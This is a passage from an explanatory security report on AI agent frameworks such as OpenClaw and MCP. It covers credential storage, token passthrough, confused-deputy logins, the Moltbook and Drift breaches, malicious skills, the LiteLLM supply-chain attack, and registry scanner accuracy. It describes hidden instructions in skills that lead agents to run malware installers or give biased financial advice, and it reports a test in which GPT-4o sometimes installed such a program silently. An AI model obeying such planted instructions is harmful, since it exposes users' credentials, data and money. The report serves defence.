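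Auth0 goes further and argues that OpenClaw should rely on delegated access rather than encryption. Auth0 sells identity services, so it has an interest in that answer. The argument has some merit, because a thief can do less with a narrow token that Nora can cancel than with a credential that gives full access. But her calendar and repository connectors already use delegated tokens, and a thief can copy those from a disk just as easily.

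The store holds protected secrets and agent-readable values. OpenClaw does not show a protected secret again after the user saves it. It passes an agent-readable value in plaintext to commands that the agent runs on the gateway, and the agent can then print the value or send it somewhere. An operator who makes a key agent-readable to get a script working loses much of the store's benefit, because hidden text in an email could again trick the agent into leaking the key.

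An optional proxy, off by default, lets the agent's commands use a protected secret without receiving its real value. The command receives an encrypted placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to web addresses the operator has approved for that secret. If hidden text led Nora's agent to send the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger could not use it. The proxy does not cover commands in a sandbox, so those cannot use the store's protected secrets.

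OpenClaw's *Secrets* acknowledges that an agent running commands directly on the host can still read files. The maintainers rely on the sandbox to prevent this and direct operators who need stronger protection to an external vault.

### Copies that nobody meant to keep

Credentials also end up in files not meant to hold them. OpenClaw's transcripts can include secrets that a user pasted or a command printed, and sandbox folders can accumulate copies of whatever the agent read. OpenClaw now removes recognisable secrets from logs and transcripts, and operators cannot switch this off. Operators can add their own patterns for detecting secrets, which suggests that the built-in ones will miss some formats.

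The best count of such accidental copies is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the command in a settings file, including any password or key in it. Some developers later publish that file with their project.

Reed (2026) reports in *SecBlog Weekly 011* that the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1 per cent) contained what Apiiro classed as a real secret. These files held 1,379 distinct secrets, more than a third of which opened a database directly. File histories, shared settings and saved transcripts brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

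Apiiro counted a secret as "real" if it was either a key in a known company's format or a password next to a public server address, and an AI reviewer also accepted it. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live. The count therefore measures how often developers publish plausible secrets, some of which may have expired. It also leaves out private repositories, where the same file would expose a key to every colleague with access.

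### Passing a token through

Model Context Protocol (MCP) connectors add another place where a login can go wrong, because an MCP server often stands between the agent and the service that holds the data. The protocol's security guidance describes two resulting failures.

In the first, known as token passthrough, the server forwards the agent's token unchanged to another service. Suppose Nora's repository connector runs on a remote server. Her agent should have one token for the connector, and the connector should have a separate token for the repository. A developer in a hurry may instead build the connector to accept a single token and pass it along to the repository, which appears to work.

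A token has an intended recipient, called its audience. If the connector does not check the audience, it may accept a token that Nora granted to an unrelated program, and a thief who stole that token could use it to get in through the connector. The repository may rely on the connector to check the token, or may treat the request as the connector's own. Its logs may then list the wrong party as the source of the thief's requests, and limits that the connector was supposed to enforce may never apply.

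The MCP specification forbids token passthrough, but Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices* calls it one of the most common bad habits in production systems. Bastion sells security and compliance services, so its claim is better read as an impression from the field than as a measurement.

### The confused deputy in MCP proxies

The guidance also covers a version of Hardy's confused deputy. An MCP proxy is a server that connects many agents to one outside service, such as a file store. The file store may recognise the proxy by a single client ID, whichever agent is using it. The proxy may also let any new agent program register itself automatically.

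An attack on Nora would use that difference:

1. Nora logs in to the file store through the proxy for a legitimate purpose and approves it. The file store leaves a cookie in her browser that records her consent to the proxy's client ID.
2. An attacker registers his own program with the proxy and gives an address that he controls as the place to return after login.
3. He sends Nora a link that starts a login for his program. When she clicks it, the file store finds the cookie, recognises the client ID and skips the consent screen.
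4. The file store sends its code to the proxy. The proxy completes the login and sends a code of its own to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the file store through the proxy as Nora.

Nora consented once, but to a different program. The file store could not tell the two programs apart because requests from both came under the proxy's name. The proxy could tell them apart, so the guidance makes it responsible for the remedy. Before it forwards a login, the proxy must ask the user to approve the specific program requesting access, and it must return users only to the exact address the program registered.

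### What the current MCP specification requires

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. Several of its main protections against these failures are older. The Model Context Protocol's June 2025 change list gave MCP servers the formal role of services that receive tokens. It also obliged the connecting software to state which server a token is for, so that a malicious server cannot collect a token that works elsewhere. Applied to Nora's repository connector, the rules are these:

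- Her agent's software must name the connector when it requests a token.
- The connector must reject tokens that were not meant for it.
- The connector must not forward her agent's token to the repository and must use a separate one.
- A proxy with a single client ID must get her consent for each program that registers with it.

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added a way to request scopes gradually. Nora could then start by granting read access to the repository and see a second consent screen only when the agent first tried to change a file. She would at least know why the connector needed the broader scope.

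The July 2026 release of MCP includes "authorization hardening" (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, 2026). Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* identifies six refinements, which concern how programs find the right login server, validate its answers and handle long-running work. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) adds that the release requires OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of the OAuth standard. In *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, the identity company Descope considers the changes to how MCP programs communicate larger than the changes to authorization.

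Those communication changes may create new leaks. According to SC Media, the network security company Akamai warns that the new version can copy sensitive data into web request headers. Servers along the way often log headers, so a secret could end up in logs that neither Nora nor the connector's developer controls.

A specification also works only if developers follow it, and Nora cannot see whether a remote connector checks a token's audience or forwards the token. The login rules matter less for connectors that run on her own laptop. These commonly read a key from a settings file or an environment variable, so she still has the problem of storing the key safely.

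### Moltbook

Some intermediary companies store tokens for their customers, so the tokens are not on the user's computer. An attacker who breaks into such a company can steal many people's tokens at once.

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and send each other messages, became popular among OpenClaw users in late January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all of the code. The site kept its data with the database company Supabase, which gives each customer a key that is allowed to appear openly in a web page. Exposing the key is safe as long as the customer sets rules about which records a visitor may see, but Moltbook had not done so.

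Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found the database key in Moltbook's code within minutes and could read and change the whole database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained 1.5 million agent tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. About 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each.

The tokens that Fortune (2026) described as API keys for 1.5 million agents were logins for Moltbook itself, not for the owners' mail and files. A thief with one could have posted as Nora's agent but could not have opened her inbox. The private conversations were more valuable, because some agents had used them to share working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plaintext.

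Write access to the database may have been worse than read access. Anyone could have added hostile instructions to an existing post, and thousands of agents with access to their owners' real accounts might then have read them.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the site had closed the last known gap by 01:00 the next morning. The first fix protected the tokens but left posts editable for another hour and a quarter. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently. Outsiders could have taken 1.5 million tokens, but Wiz did not report that criminals had exploited the fault.

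### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, thieves used tokens from an intermediary called Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites sold by the American firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, sales and support requests. Each customer had approved the connection once, and Drift held the resulting tokens.

The break-in started months earlier, in Salesloft's GitHub account. An intruder had access to the account from March to June 2025, downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user, according to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

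From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used those tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Google, which tracks the group as UNC6395, concluded that they mainly wanted more credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how they searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers had presumably pasted some of these into support requests, much as Nora's colleagues might paste a password into the team chat.

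Salesforce answered the thieves' requests because they came with valid tokens, not because of a flaw in its core platform. The thieves tried to hide the theft by deleting records of their queries, but the underlying logs survived, so customers could still check what data had been taken.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, which ended the thieves' access to Salesforce through Drift. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. It listed revoking tokens and resetting passwords as separate steps.

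The scopes limited some of the damage. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves could open only the mail accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The larger figure includes organisations that might have lost data, while the smaller one leaves out any that were still checking or preferred not to say. Neither figure is a count of companies known to have had data stolen.

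CyberScoop noted after the September update that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered its GitHub account and moved from there into the cloud environment, or why the tokens were stored there. Because Drift held the tokens, a customer could have protected its own passwords and computers perfectly and still had its records stolen. The customer could, however, decide whether to connect Drift, how much data to let it read and whether to leave passwords in support requests.

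## Malicious skills, plug-ins and dependencies

To steal the tokens on Nora's laptop, a thief has to get something onto it that will collect them. Add-ons are an easy way to do this because she installs them herself. Two of her three skills came from strangers, and her repository connector relies on code libraries whose names she has never seen.

### What an add-on's author gains

A skill's author can reach Nora's accounts through the model. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that OpenClaw passed a skill's text to the model without marking who wrote it. Once the model has read the agenda skill, it can follow the skill author's instructions as readily as Nora's.

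Malicious scripts and native plug-ins can do harm without going through the model. A skill's scripts run with Nora's permissions unless a sandbox confines them, and a native plug-in can probably read the keys the gateway holds in memory.

Ordinary software packages carry some of the same risk. If Nora installs a package from PyPI, Python's public package registry, its code also runs with her permissions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that language runtimes and containers often limit conventional malware, while a malicious skill avoids these limits by using the agent's own access. This difference is smaller on a laptop, where many people run packages outside any container.

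Skills differ from packages in other respects. A skill can do harm through written instructions alone, which give a malware scanner little to detect. Its author can have the agent send mail as Nora without seeing her token. Whether an attack works also depends on the model, since one model may refuse an instruction that another follows.

The attacks below used skills or libraries rather than OpenClaw plug-ins. For plug-ins, Suwansathit and colleagues point to flaws in OpenClaw's own code, including a critical path-traversal flaw in the installation process. Path-traversal flaws can let an archive write files outside its intended folder.

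### ClawHavoc: an installer that the user runs

Suppose Nora had searched ClawHub at the end of January 2026 for a skill to manage Google mail and calendars. She might have found one of 17 fakes. When she first used it, her agent would have read its instructions and told her that the skill needed a helper program.

On Windows, the link led to an archive that was password-protected so that antivirus scanners could not look inside. On a Mac, it led to a page with a command that downloaded an infostealer when pasted into the Terminal and run. The skill itself contained no malware. As Snyk, a software security company, put it, "The user executes the code, not the agent." OpenClaw's command approvals would not have helped, because Nora would have run the command in her own terminal, outside the framework.

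Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill of this kind called yahoofinance. It had no financial functions and was made only to get the agent to pass on the installation instructions. A user who would be suspicious of these instructions on an unfamiliar web page may trust them when they come from an assistant that has been sorting their mail for weeks.

The security company Koi (2026) named this campaign ClawHavoc. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used his OpenClaw bot to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and he checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical tactics. The malicious skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names resembled that of ClawHub's command-line tool.

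The Mac malware belonged to a family called Atomic, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and SSH keys, which give access to servers and code repositories. The Windows version could also record keystrokes.

Trend Micro analysed two samples of the campaign's Mac malware and found that they ignored .env files, where people often keep the keys for their models. They took documents from the Desktop, Downloads and Documents folders, along with passwords from Apple's keychain. These samples, at least, seem to have used the agent mainly to reach the user's other data. This casts some doubt on Auth0's suggestion that the campaign was mainly after agents' own credentials.

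Koi found one skill that directly targeted the agent's credentials. A fake weather tool called rankaj, which was not part of ClawHavoc, copied OpenClaw's .env file to an outside address. Two other skills outside the campaign searched a prediction market as promised, but a line hidden in their code gave an attacker remote control of the computer. All three attacks worked without the user installing anything else.

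### What ClawHub did

Koi gave ClawHub its full list for removal. Steinberger also added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. The clean-up was uneven at first. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that disappeared on 3 February while a variant stayed available.

OpenSourceMalware complained in *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) that its researchers had contacted the maintainers several times before Steinberger replied. Most of the skills were still in the project's public GitHub repository then, and OpenSourceMalware understood his reply to mean that the team would not remove them. Trend Micro later found that the 39 skills it studied were gone from ClawHub but still in the repository.

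Removing a skill from the registry does not remove malware from computers that have already run it. Unit 42 found that some skills posing as auto-updaters created a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers after the user had deleted the skill.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in ClawHub's registry, which had grown to more than 10,700. ClawHub began working with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, but the same trick worked again after an account published two assistants for TradingView, a market-charting service, on 17 May. Both included the same extra installation step, which led to a different infostealer on a new server.

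Unit 42 found these two skills while studying the registry from February to May. It also found omnicogg, which delivered the original Atomic malware. The security company JFrog had publicly identified omnicogg in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted these three skills and two others after Unit 42 reported them, and banned the accounts behind them.

### Counts of the same skills

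Several firms counted ClawHavoc's malicious skills at about the same time, so their totals should not be added together. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills on 2 February. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 and Koi counted 341. Trend Micro counted 39 and noted that they overlapped heavily with Koi's.

The definitions also differ slightly. OpenSourceMalware describes one of its 386 skills, a Tesla skill, as "currently not malicious", and apparently included it because its author had also published malware. Koi counted skills that Yomtov confirmed as malicious.

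The most recent large figure comes from a study by the security company Acronis, which found over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills. The skills posed as utilities and delivered trojans, infostealers and cryptocurrency miners, which use a victim's computer to earn money for someone else. Pogorelec (2026) reported on the study in November in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, but SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* had already described the same finding in the spring.

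Acronis traced the skills to 13 accounts. One of them, hightower6eu, published 334 of the 575, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*. OpenSourceMalware had attributed 354 skills to hightower6eu in early February and noted that ClawHub had already deleted the account. More than half of the November figure therefore appears to come from the first wave. A second account published 199 skills, which is most of the rest.

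All of these firms sell security products or services, or promote their own threat databases. Koi's report recommends a scanning skill that Koi built, and Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, now sells Koi's software. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and several teams linked the early skills to the same server, but it is a reason to check whether a new headline describes new skills.

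### Instructions that the agent carries out

An agent with a shell tool can run the installer itself. In the skills that Trend Micro studied, the instructions named a required program and a web page that explained how to install it. OpenClaw could open the page, read the command and run it without asking the user to copy anything.

Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped, but GPT-4o sometimes installed the program silently and otherwise kept asking the user to install a "driver". Trend Micro did not report how many times it ran the test, and both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

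After GPT-4o ran the installer, the Mac malware still needed the user to enter their password in a fake dialogue box, then grant it permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro points out that OpenClaw users might already have granted the Finder permission.

Two of Unit 42's finds made money from the agent without installing malware:

- **Biased advice:** money-radar claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the author's server and use the referral links in it. The author could earn a commission on what looked like impartial advice.
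- **Pooled money:** letssendit told agents to send cryptocurrency to a wallet that the skill's author controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the author would buy a new token at its lowest price before giving any to them. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand, and the author could sell to them at a profit.

Neither skill needed to steal a password. For Nora, the equivalent might be an agenda skill that recommends its author's preferred video-call service in every invitation. She would probably find that much harder to notice than a missing invoice. Unit 42 did not say how many users followed money-radar's links or how much money agents sent to letssendit.

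Money-radar's author could also change its recommendations at any time by editing the list on the server. Checking the files before installation would not have shown Nora what the skill would recommend a month later.

### A clean skill that changes later

An attacker can also publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and then change the files. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents such a case on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker copied the skills of a popular AI tool called Paperclip and published them under a similar name:

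- **2 July 2026:** the attacker copied Paperclip's entire code into a look-alike GitHub organisation.
- **5 July:** the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals.
- **6 July:** the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding program but left the skills clean.
- **11 July:** the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The leading skill ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day.
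- **30 July:** the attacker made the malware run whenever someone installed the copied program.
- **2 August:** Vercel and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, removed the skills and the code within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

The main skill files described legitimate tasks and told the agent to open the setup guide only if Paperclip was missing. The guide told the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. It also described the attacker's copy as the only supported version and warned against the genuine package. Someone who read only the main skill files would have seen nothing suspicious.

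The downloaded program was an infostealer. It searched up to 127 file locations on a Mac or Linux computer for SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, and the settings of AI coding tools and agents, then sent what it found to the attacker.

Zenity Labs discovered the skills on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a test environment for a conference talk. By then they had been malicious for three weeks. The same attacker published two infostealer packages on PyPI in July, and outside researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference in detection time suggests that far more people were checking new Python packages than new skills.

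People who installed the skills before 11 July presumably kept the clean setup instructions until they next updated. The risk is the same as with the bad update to Nora's agenda skill, except that the Paperclip attacker controlled the copy from the start. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that someone appeared to have reserved for future attacks.

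### LiteLLM: a library that many tools import

Nora could avoid every unfamiliar skill and still run an attacker's code if one of her tools imports a compromised library. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use models from different companies through one interface. Agent frameworks and MCP servers may install it automatically, so many people have it without having chosen to install it.

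On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the real LiteLLM. They did so by first breaking into Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities:

1. **Trivy's token:** the attackers, known as TeamPCP, stole an access token from the Trivy project. Its developer, Aqua Security, tried to replace the leaked credentials but left a way in, according to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).
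2. **Trivy's users:** on 19 March, the attackers altered 76 of the 77 version labels for Trivy's GitHub automation, as Akamai describes. Projects that ran the scanner could then run the attackers' code too.
3. **LiteLLM's credentials:** LiteLLM used Trivy in the automated system that tested and released its code. That system also held the credentials for publishing on PyPI, and the attackers took them.
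4. **The malicious versions:** the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.

The first version ran its malicious code only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM. Installing the second version was enough to run the code, as Willison explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the targets as SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers.

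The company FutureSearch (2026) first reported the malware to PyPI. A connector in the code editor Cursor had pulled in LiteLLM, and a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed. Trend Micro argues that the theft would have gone unnoticed without this bug. Hundreds of bots flooded the GitHub discussion of the problem, and someone using the project owner's account closed it as "not planned".

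LiteLLM states that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. lilMONSTER, citing PyPI's incident report, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. The longer figure seems more plausible, because Integrity360 reports that FutureSearch discovered the malicious versions at 11:48, more than an hour after the first upload. LiteLLM also warned anyone who had installed the library up to 16:00 that day.

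Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image specified an exact, older version. Many other projects accepted whatever version was newest. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* counts 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which allowed the malicious version.

OpenClaw is written mainly in TypeScript, so a Python library like LiteLLM would more likely reach Nora through a connector or a skill's script. A connector that downloaded the latest versions of its dependencies that morning could have exposed every key in her environment variables, even if the connector's author had done nothing wrong.

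### Downloads and actual victims

The published usage figures measure different steps on the way to a theft, and none of them counts victims.

| Case | Published figure | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| hightower6eu's skills on ClawHub | Almost 7,000 downloads (OpenSourceMalware) | How many people ran the installer |
| Variant of the fake ClawHub tool | Nearly 100 installations (Snyk) | How many people followed its instructions |
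| Paperclip copies on skills.sh | More than 1.7 million installs (Zenity Labs) | How many people were involved, or whose agent opened the setup guide |
| LiteLLM | 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes (BestHub) | How many were automated builds, and what secrets those computers held |
| LiteLLM and Telnyx together | More than 119,000 downloads (lilMONSTER) | The same |

The ClawHub figure works out to about 20 downloads for each of hightower6eu's 354 skills. Some of those downloads probably came from researchers, since several firms were examining the registry that week.

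The 1.7 million figure needs even more caution because Zenity Labs added up installs across a family of skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, so one person could be counted several times. Several of the skills had close to 300,000 installs each, which is consistent with people installing the whole set at once. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. TechRadar used the word "victims" in its headline but acknowledged in the article that the installs do not represent unique users.

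There is little evidence of actual losses from the malicious skills. Koi, OpenSourceMalware, Trend Micro, Unit 42 and Zenity Labs show in detail what the malware could take, but they do not name a person or company that lost money or data. Some people probably did, because a server from the ClawHavoc campaign was still delivering malware more than three months after researchers exposed it, and criminals have little reason to maintain a server that earns them nothing. However, some of that server's victims may never have used ClawHub.

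LiteLLM itself is a confirmed victim of the LiteLLM incident, because the attackers stole its publishing credentials and used them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and Telnyx, a kit for building phone services, to a token exposed through Trivy. What happened to the people who installed those releases is much less clear. Datadog Security Labs sensibly advises users to treat every credential on an affected computer as exposed, but this does not establish how many credentials the attackers received or used. FutureSearch, whose report alerted PyPI, said that none of its users were affected.

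## How registries vet add-ons and how well scanners work

Nora cannot check every script in every skill she installs, so she relies partly on ClawHub to keep harmful ones out. At the start of February 2026, ClawHub published skills without any formal review. By late November, several scanners and a language model examined each release. But the scanners often disagree. Two reviewers checked a sample by hand and found that even the most sensitive scanner had missed more than a third of the skills that deserved a closer look.

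### ClawHub's checks during 2026

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that publishers log in to ClawHub with a GitHub account. ClawHub can therefore ban a publisher's account, though the publisher can presumably open another one. Skills.sh doesn't require a login. It lists a skill after somebody installs it from GitHub with the registry's command-line tool, if the tool is reporting usage data.

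After the ClawHavoc campaign, OpenClaw connected ClawHub to VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines. The February process worked as follows:

1. ClawHub packed the skill's files into an archive and computed its hash, a fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
2. It looked up the hash in VirusTotal's database and uploaded the archive if VirusTotal had not analysed it before.
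3. A Gemini language model read the package, starting with SKILL.md, and summarised what it did, such as downloading code or reading sensitive data.
4. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.
5. It scanned every active skill again each day.

OpenClaw warned that harmful instructions written in ordinary language would not match a virus signature, and that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

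By early March, ClawHub was also running ClawScan, its own scanner based on a language model. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) records the scanner's 4 March verdict on a skill named Claw Secure Auditor. The skill's documentation advertised VirusTotal and sandbox checks and asked for an API key, but its script ran only simple local checks and exempted itself from them. ClawScan rated the skill suspicious because of this mismatch, which a virus scanner would probably have missed.

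On 1 June, OpenClaw announced that it had added SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that checks for hidden instructions, excessive capabilities and differences between a skill's described and actual behavior. ClawScan now judged each skill on its origin, its moderation history and the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and static analysis, which searches files for risky patterns without running them. Each skill also received a Skill Card listing its publisher, its capabilities and ClawScan's findings.

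OpenClaw also released ClawScan as a command-line tool, listed on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of Go software. Outside researchers can use it to test the registry's methods, but attackers can also use it to test a malicious skill, revising the skill until it passes.

The September version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent and described VirusTotal as supporting evidence. The late November version no longer lists VirusTotal among the parts of an audit and does not explain why. VirusTotal may still run in the background, but if ClawHub has dropped it, the loss could be serious, because VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious at the end of May.

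The audit page gives each release a status to guide users' response and a risk level based on how much power the release has in normal use. Nora's agenda skill might get "Review" with medium risk because it can change her calendar, even if its author is honest. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk.

### Reports, bans and appeals

Signed-in ClawHub users can report malicious listings, impersonation or suspicious installation steps. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that ClawHub can hide a listing during a review, ban its publisher and revoke the publisher's tokens. ClawHub also checks daily for signs of abusive publishing. A publisher above the ban threshold gets an automatic warning, and ClawHub may act automatically if the next scan after the warning's deadline still puts the publisher above the threshold.

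ClawHub acknowledges in its rules that a warning signal "does not prove abuse by itself", and honest publishers do get flagged. Owners can request a rescan if they think ClawHub has wrongly held or flagged their work. In one month around April 2026, OpenClaw closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues. About 460 of them, roughly two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly flagged as "suspicious" by the automated scanner. These figures do not give an error rate, because OpenClaw did not report how many flags it issued or how many authors never appealed.

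### Growth and missing feedback

Moderators had to do this while the registry was growing quickly. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared snapshots of ClawHub and found that it grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days between March and June. Listings created in March and April made up 63 per cent of the June total.

Users did little of the checking. Of the June listings, 77.86 per cent had neither a star nor a comment, and 1.72 per cent had a comment. Stars and comments are also weak signs of review, since people can star a skill without reading it.

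Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of the 64,324 skills they could read for signs of 12 privileged capabilities, such as running shell commands, using credentials or deleting files. They found signs of at least one capability in 85.06 per cent of these skills and of four or more in about a quarter. Signs of shell commands appeared in 58 per cent and signs of network access in 57 per cent.

These figures measure what skills appear able to do, not how many are dangerous. The search relied mostly on text patterns, so even a link to a skill's documentation could count as a sign of network access. The researchers had not yet tested the search against human labels. Most useful skills, including all three of Nora's, would match something in the search.

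Xiong and Zhang found that none of seven simple features, including downloads, stars and number of versions, consistently predicted which listings would still be visible later. In the March data, listings that disappeared tended to have more downloads than those that stayed, but in the June data they tended to have fewer. Listings can disappear for many reasons, so this test did not measure safety, but the result is a reason to leave download counts out of a trust score.

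### Why the scanners disagree

Xiong and Zhang studied three scanners: VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. In June, 61,990 listings had a usable result from all three. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38 per cent. At least one flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 67,453 skills from 31 May. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, so they were studying their own tools. SkillSpector flagged 48.71 per cent of the skills, VirusTotal 7.75 per cent and static analysis 6.57 per cent. Of the skills with any flag, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one scanner.

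Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in files, while SkillSpector checks what authority instructions give the agent. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73 per cent and SkillSpector 7 per cent. Of the 25,504 it judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13 per cent and SkillSpector 75 per cent.

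Some skills are hard even for a person to classify. Koc and colleagues describe a Roku remote control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It was genuine, but it could take commands through Telegram and a local channel without clear limits on who could send them. Its description did not properly disclose this, and ClawScan labeled it suspicious. Another skill openly helped agents get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawScan labeled it malicious, although its likely victims were websites rather than the people who installed it.

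Agreement would not prove that the scanners were right. ClawScan's verdicts come from a language model and SkillSpector also uses one, so the two may make the same mistakes. Measuring accuracy requires a separate human review.

### An audit by human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang made such a comparison, but only 276 skills met all their conditions, which included having current files that exactly matched an archived copy from March. They could not refresh the archive because OpenClaw's public repository of skills had since become inaccessible. The 276 skills therefore exclude new skills and recent updates, where an attacker's changes would be.

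At least one scanner had flagged 122 of the 276 skills. The researchers sampled 80 of these and 100 of the 154 that no scanner had flagged. Two reviewers with experience in the field labelled all 180 without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 deserved a flag.

A flag meant that the reviewers saw a specific concern that warranted human review, for example about privacy or money. This covers much more than malice, so a skill written carelessly but in good faith could deserve a flag. Openly using a sensitive capability was not grounds for a flag if the skill had adequate safeguards.

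Three rates describe each scanner's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of skills deserving a flag that receive one, specificity is the share of other skills that the scanner doesn't flag, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The researchers weighted the sampled cases so that the rates describe all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
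| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

The language-model scanner found the most problems but also raised the most false alarms. Static analysis rarely flagged a harmless skill but missed nearly four-fifths of those it should have flagged. Its precision appears to be the highest, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 57 to 92 per cent and overlaps with the language model's. VirusTotal's sensitivity is low partly because the definition of a problem includes careless handling of private data, which VirusTotal was not designed to detect.

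The reviewers would still have flagged about 24 per cent of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged.

### What these rates would mean across ClawHub

The scanner's precision of 67 per cent depends on how common the problem is among the skills it checks. The rates in the table imply that about 39 per cent of the audited pool deserved a flag. If fewer skills deserved one, a much larger share of the same scanner's flags would be false alarms.

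Suppose that 1 per cent of the 65,175 June listings, or about 652, deserved a flag. The language-model scanner would correctly flag about 398 of them (61.06 per cent) and miss about 254. It would also wrongly flag about 12,079 of the other 64,523 listings (18.72 per cent).

| Scanner | Correct flags | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 398 | 254 | 12,079 | 3.2% |
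| Static analysis | 141 | 511 | 2,981 | 4.5% |
| VirusTotal | 164 | 488 | 9,975 | 1.6% |

Only about one in 31 of the language model's 12,477 flags would be correct. A moderator who spent ten minutes on each flag would need a full year of 40-hour weeks to review them all. If ClawHub instead blocked every flagged skill automatically, it would remove about 30 acceptable skills for each one that deserved attention.

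The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and is probably too low for the reviewers' broad definition. The language-model scanner flagged 22,863 listings, nearly twice as many as in the example, so either more than 1 per cent deserved a flag or the scanner raises more false alarms outside the audited pool. A rate of 1 per cent or less is more plausible for outright malware, but the audit did not measure how well the scanners detect malware specifically.

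### Why published rates of unsafe skills differ

Published estimates of how many skills are unsafe range from a fraction of 1 per cent to almost half. Researchers have counted different things:
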